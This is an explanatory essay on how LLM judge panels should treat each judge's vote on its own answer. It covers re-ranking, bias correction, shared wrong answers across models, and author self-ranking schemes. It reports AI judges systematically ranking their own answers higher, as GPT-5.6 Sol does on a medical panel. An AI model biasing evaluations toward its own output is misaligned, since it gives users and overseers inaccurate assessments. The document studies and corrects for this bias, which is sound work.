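A panel that averages its judges' rankings needs a rule for the rank each judge gives its own answer. Karpathy's council counts this self-vote like any other. A panel could instead drop the self-vote, or delete the judge's own answer and re-rank the rest, or correct the self-vote for the judge's measured self-preference.

### Counting self-votes or dropping them

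On a panel of n models, the self-vote makes up 1/n of an answer's average rank, so it improves the average by a fraction of the model's bias:

average rank with self-vote = outside rank − answer rank bias/n

If every model had the same bias, all the averages would improve equally and the order would stay the same. On the medical panel, the biases differed enough to change it. The average ranks that Ansari and colleagues published include self-votes, and they put GPT-5.6 Sol (4.30) just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (4.39). Our own arithmetic removes the self-votes by adding back an eighth of each model's bias:

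Sol: 4.30 + 2.94/8 = 4.67

Sonnet: 4.39 + 0.65/8 = 4.47

Sonnet is now ahead, so Sol's lead came entirely from its own vote. The other six models keep their places. On a panel of four, the same biases would shift the averages twice as far.

Margalit and colleagues left self-ratings out of their ranking for this reason. They also cite research on how groups choose winners from among their own members, where a common rule is that no member's report should directly decide whether that member wins.

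Dropping self-votes works less well with scores than with ranks, because a harsh judge then spares its own answer from its harshness. In the invented panel of four used earlier to compare measures of self-preference, judge B scored every answer 1.5 points lower than the other judges would have. The judges' rankings put answer A ahead of answer B, but the average scores depend on how the panel treats self-scores:

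| Average score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| With self-scores | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Without self-scores | 3.83 | 4.00 |
| Without self-scores, after adding 1.5 to judge B's scores | 4.33 | 4.00 |

Dropping the self-scores wrongly puts B ahead, because B is a harsh judge whose scores still lower A's average but no longer lower B's own. On a panel of 12, a judge one point harsher than the rest gains only 1/11 of a point this way. A small panel that uses scores should correct for each judge's harshness before it drops the self-scores.

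### Rivals pushed down the ranking

A judge that moves its own answer up three places also moves three rivals down one place each. Dropping the self-vote still leaves those rivals one place lower.

Each row of the next table is one judge's ranking, with the judge's vote on its own answer in bold. Among the other judges' answers, Judge Z ranks X's first, then Y's, then W's. Z's own answer belongs last, but Z ranks it second.

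| Judge | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer W | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Y | 2 | **1** | 3 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 1 | **3** | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 4 | **2** |

Without the self-votes, X's average rank is 1.67 and Y's is 2.00. If Z had ranked itself last, Y would have been second in Z's ranking and also averaged 1.67. Z's vote for itself therefore kept Y from tying for first place, even though the panel dropped that vote.

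To avoid this, the panel can remove each judge's own answer from that judge's ranking and move the answers below it up one place. Z's ranking becomes X, Y, W, whatever place Z gave itself. X and Y then both average 1.33, which restores the tie. When the judges agree, the method keeps their order, because an answer that all n judges put in place t gets an average of (t × (n − 2) + 1)/(n − 1) after re-ranking, which rises steadily with t.

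On the medical panel, Sol moved its own answers up by almost three places on average, so it pushed its rivals down by almost three places in total. The other judges ranked Sonnet close to Sol, so Sonnet was probably often one of the rivals pushed down. If Sol pushed Sonnet down one place on every question, Sonnet's outside rank would be 1/7 of a place (0.14) worse than it should be. Sonnet moved its own answers up much less, so it had less effect on Sol's outside rank. Re-ranking would probably widen Sonnet's lead, but checking this requires the individual rankings.

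Re-ranking removes the effect of where a judge places itself, but the judge may also favour other models that write like it. On the medical panel, judges seemed to favour answers from the other model from the same company almost as much as their own. A panel with two models from one company can delete both models' answers from each of their rankings. Karpathy's default panel has one model from each of four companies, so it doesn't need this step.

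### Correcting for measured self-preference

A panel could keep the self-vote and add the judge's answer rank bias to it. But if the bias comes from the same rankings, the correction achieves nothing:

self-rank + (outside rank − self-rank) = outside rank

On average, the corrected vote matches the other judges' opinion. It can add information only if the panel measures the bias on earlier questions and applies it to new ones. Sol's average self-rank is 1.74, and its correction is 2.94. If Sol ranks its own answer fifth, the corrected vote is 5 + 2.94 = 7.94, a strong vote against the answer. But whenever Sol ranks its own answer first, the corrected vote is 3.94, even if the answer deserves first place.

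The bias estimate also has to come from similar questions. Sol's bias averaged +2.94 on single answers but only +0.89 in the medical consultations. Applying the first figure to the consultations would overcorrect Sol's self-vote by 2.05 places and worsen its average rank by 2.05/8, or 0.26 places. That is more than the 0.20 places between Sol and Sonnet in the example above. Most panels would therefore do better to delete each judge's own answer from its ranking and re-rank the rest, which requires no estimate of bias.

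### When votes can reveal the true order

Even without self-votes, the judges' verdicts may not reveal which model is best. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when a panel can recover the true order of the models without an answer key. They represented judges and models as points in a geometric space, but the simplest case needs only one equation. Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

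share accepted = f + p × (a − f)

If a is larger than f, and both are the same for every model, the model with more accepted answers has more right answers. The panel can then rank the models correctly without knowing a, f or p. Self-preference breaks this rule because a judge is more likely to accept its own answers.

Vossler and colleagues proved that a panel can still recover the order without any self-votes if it has at least two judges and four models, and if each judge treats all the models other than itself alike. Suppose models 1 and 2 are the judges, and the table shows the share of answers each accepts:

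| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | – | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 65% | – | 60% | 80% |

Model 2 is better than model 1, even though model 1 scores 65% and model 2 scores 60%. Those scores come from different judges, but both judges also scored models 3 and 4, which provide a common scale. Judge 1 puts model 2 halfway between them, since (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5. Judge 2 puts model 1 only a quarter of the way from the lower to the higher, since (65 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.25. These fractions don't depend on how lenient the judges are.

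With three or more score levels, the true order of the models can be impossible to recover, however many judges and questions there are. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two models as bad (1), middling (2) or good (3). Model X gets 20 bad, 60 middling and 20 good, and model Y gets 32, 30 and 38. If the judge is always right, Y is better, with an average of 2.06 against 2.00. But if the judge wrongly marks a quarter of middling answers as bad, X really has 80 middling and 20 good answers, while Y has 22 bad, 40 middling and 38 good. X is then better, with an average of 2.20 against 2.16. The judge's marks are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which model is better.

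These proofs assume unlimited data and concern scores rather than ranks. A judge that favours long answers may also violate the assumption that it treats all other models alike. Still, on questions with definite answers, the result supports asking judges whether each answer is right or wrong before asking for finer scores.

Vossler and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini judge 19 models. Excluding each judge's verdicts on its own model family raised the ranking's correlation with the true order from 0.760 to 0.818 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 0.749 to 0.773 on maths problems. On MMLU Pro, a broader set of multiple-choice questions, the correlation fell from 0.846 to 0.822. This may be because the exclusion left each Claude and GPT model with only one judge. A larger panel loses less information when it drops a vote.

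### When every judge agrees that an answer is poor

When a model and the other judges all rank its answer low, the model's own rank is further evidence of error only if it provides information that the other ranks don't. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and the other judges give a low rank four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. An answer they rank low then has a 50% chance of being wrong. If, among those answers, a low self-rank is twice as common for wrong answers as for right ones, it raises the chance to 67%, but if it is equally common for both, the chance stays at 50%.

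Shared errors can make the self-rank worthless. In a reversed version of the counting example, three models fail to subtract the overlap and answer 28, while D correctly answers 24. The three judges rank D last because its answer contradicts theirs. D may also treat their matching answers as evidence of its own error and rank itself last, in which case all four judges agree on a wrong ranking.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different companies share wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 four-option GPQA questions. The table shows how many questions both models got wrong and how often they chose the same wrong option.

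| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The result for Opus wasn't statistically significant. All four models got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. Ding calls the comparison exploratory and notes that a few GPQA questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, so models that answered correctly could appear to share an error.

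Asking the same judge again also provides only weak confirmation. In Ding's main study, 53 people on a graduate course each collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, points out that participants wrote their own prompts, so the results mix differences between prompts with the model's own variation. Ding repeated part of the study with one fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more often than GPT-4.1 mini did, but was no more accurate.

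The order of the options explains some of the agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same on only 35% of questions. A judge that always reads a panel's answers in the same order might likewise rank them consistently partly because of that order.

These experiments tested how models answer questions, so their results may not apply to agreement between judges' rankings. Margalit and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.609 between two judges' scores. Some of this agreement must reflect real quality, since the panel's scores closely followed accuracy on questions with known answers. But Margalit and colleagues warn that judges may also agree because they share preferences or errors. *Position*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports a similar problem among AI reviewers of scientific papers, which agreed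 with one another too much.

On open-ended questions, a low rank from everyone may also mean that an answer is unusual. In *LLM councils show groupthink*, Krishnan (2026) tested what happens to unusual ideas on eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Krishnan had a model break the original answers into separate ideas, and two judges rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them. One idea they rated highly was to recover lost customer data by asking users to confirm doubtful details when they next logged in.

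A council like Karpathy's kept 24% of the good ideas that only one model had proposed and about a third of those that several models had proposed. When one model blended the answers without peer review, it kept 22% of the single-model ideas. Choosing one whole answer kept about 37% of them, but there seem to have been only three answers to choose from, so a random choice would have kept about a third.

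The number of shared ideas was small, and no people rated the results. The experiment measured only what reached the final text, so it doesn't show whether the rankings or the chairman removed the unusual ideas. But it is a good reason to read an answer before discarding it, even if everyone ranked it last, especially when the task calls for originality.

### Ranking one's own work

Self-preference distorts a model's ranking of its own answer against other models' answers. If the model ranks only its own answers, a preference that raises them all equally doesn't change their order. Its ranking can then add information that outside judges lack.

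*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2021) proposed using this kind of ranking at scientific conferences. An author who submits several papers ranks them from best to worst. The method then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit the author's order, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. For example, suppose reviewers give 6, 8 and 5 to the papers an author ranks first, second and third. The first two scores contradict the author's order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 7, 7 and 5. If the papers deserve 7.5, 7 and 5, the sum of squared errors falls from 3.25 to 0.25.

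Su proved that authors do best on average by ranking their papers truthfully if they know the true order, the reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper, and each extra point on a paper benefits the author at least as much as the point before. Under these conditions, the adjusted scores are on average at least as accurate as the original ones.

The condition on benefits matters because a false ranking can raise a weak paper's score. Suppose reviewers give an author's better paper 8 and the weaker one 6. A truthful ranking leaves the scores unchanged, while a reversed ranking changes both to 7. An author who gains most from one outstanding paper should rank truthfully. But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 7, and the author cares only about the number of acceptances, lying gets two papers accepted instead of one.

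The benefit is greatest when reviewers' scores are noisy and the author has many papers. An author with one paper has nothing to rank. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) adapted the method to papers with several authors, for example by averaging the scores that result from each author's ranking. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the experiment, acknowledges that authors have a stake in the result and may not give credible information.

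*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to public rankings of language models. On Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine each model's score. A company can exploit luck in the votes by submitting near-identical copies of a model, because it benefits from whichever copy scores highest. In simulations based on Arena's data, one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more.

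Under the You-Rank-We-Rank method, each company ranks its own models, and each model's score is capped at the lowest score among the models the company ranked above it. If a company ranks copy A above copy B, and they score 1.2 and 1.5, B's score falls to 1.2. The company gains nothing from B's lucky result because it had to choose its preferred copy in advance. Su's method would have given both copies 1.35, so B's luck would have raised A's score. In the simulations, extra copies gave almost no advantage under You-Rank-We-Rank.

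A company can still have a reason to lie if its best model is closed, its second-best is open, and it mainly wants to win the separate ranking of open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will drag down the open one. Hays and colleagues showed that capping scores separately within each ranking removes this incentive, provided the company submits one copy of each model. Truthful ranking is also close to the best strategy under the original method when there are enough votes.

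You-Rank-We-Rank can work even when the companies' rankings contain errors. In simulations with about 300 models, it usually improved accuracy until correcting them would have taken about as many swaps of neighbouring models as there were models.

A panel could use Su's method by having each model write several answers to a question and rank them before the other judges score them. A model has no papers to get accepted or products to sell, so the incentive to lie is less of a concern than whether the model can identify its best answer. The geometry forecasts by ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra suggest that some models can partly do this. But a model biased toward familiar wording may rank its most predictable answer first, and if all its answers contain the same mistake, the ranking won't reveal it. Su and Hays and colleagues studied rankings by people and companies, so researchers would still have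 to test whether models rank their own answers well enough to help a panel.

### What a user can do with a low self-rank

Someone who uses Karpathy's program can start by removing the self-vote from each average rank:

outside rank = (n × average rank − self-rank)/(n − 1)

Counting self-votes penalises a model for ranking itself low. Suppose model D has an average rank of 2.5 and ranked itself fourth, while model E has an average of 2.25 and ranked itself first. The program lists E ahead of D. But D's outside rank is (4 × 2.5 − 4)/3 = 2.00 and E's is (4 × 2.25 − 1)/3 = 2.67, so the other judges ranked D higher on average.

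A user with the full rankings can also remove each judge's own answer from that judge's ranking and re-rank the rest, then shuffle the answers and ask the judges to rank them again to see whether the order holds. If D's answer stays near the bottom, the user should check it against the others for factual disagreements. When the question has a definite answer, an outside source or a calculation can settle the disagreement better than another vote from a model that may share the panel's mistake.

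A low self-rank is a reason to look at the answer again, but it justifies giving the model's other votes extra weight only if tests have shown that the model's self-ranks reveal errors the other judges miss.

When D ranks its own answer last and the other judges rank it high, the most useful evidence is probably D's written review of the answers. A vague complaint about depth gives the user little to check. But if D points out that its answer of 28 counts some numbers twice, the user can confirm the error in a few seconds, however many judges preferred the answer.
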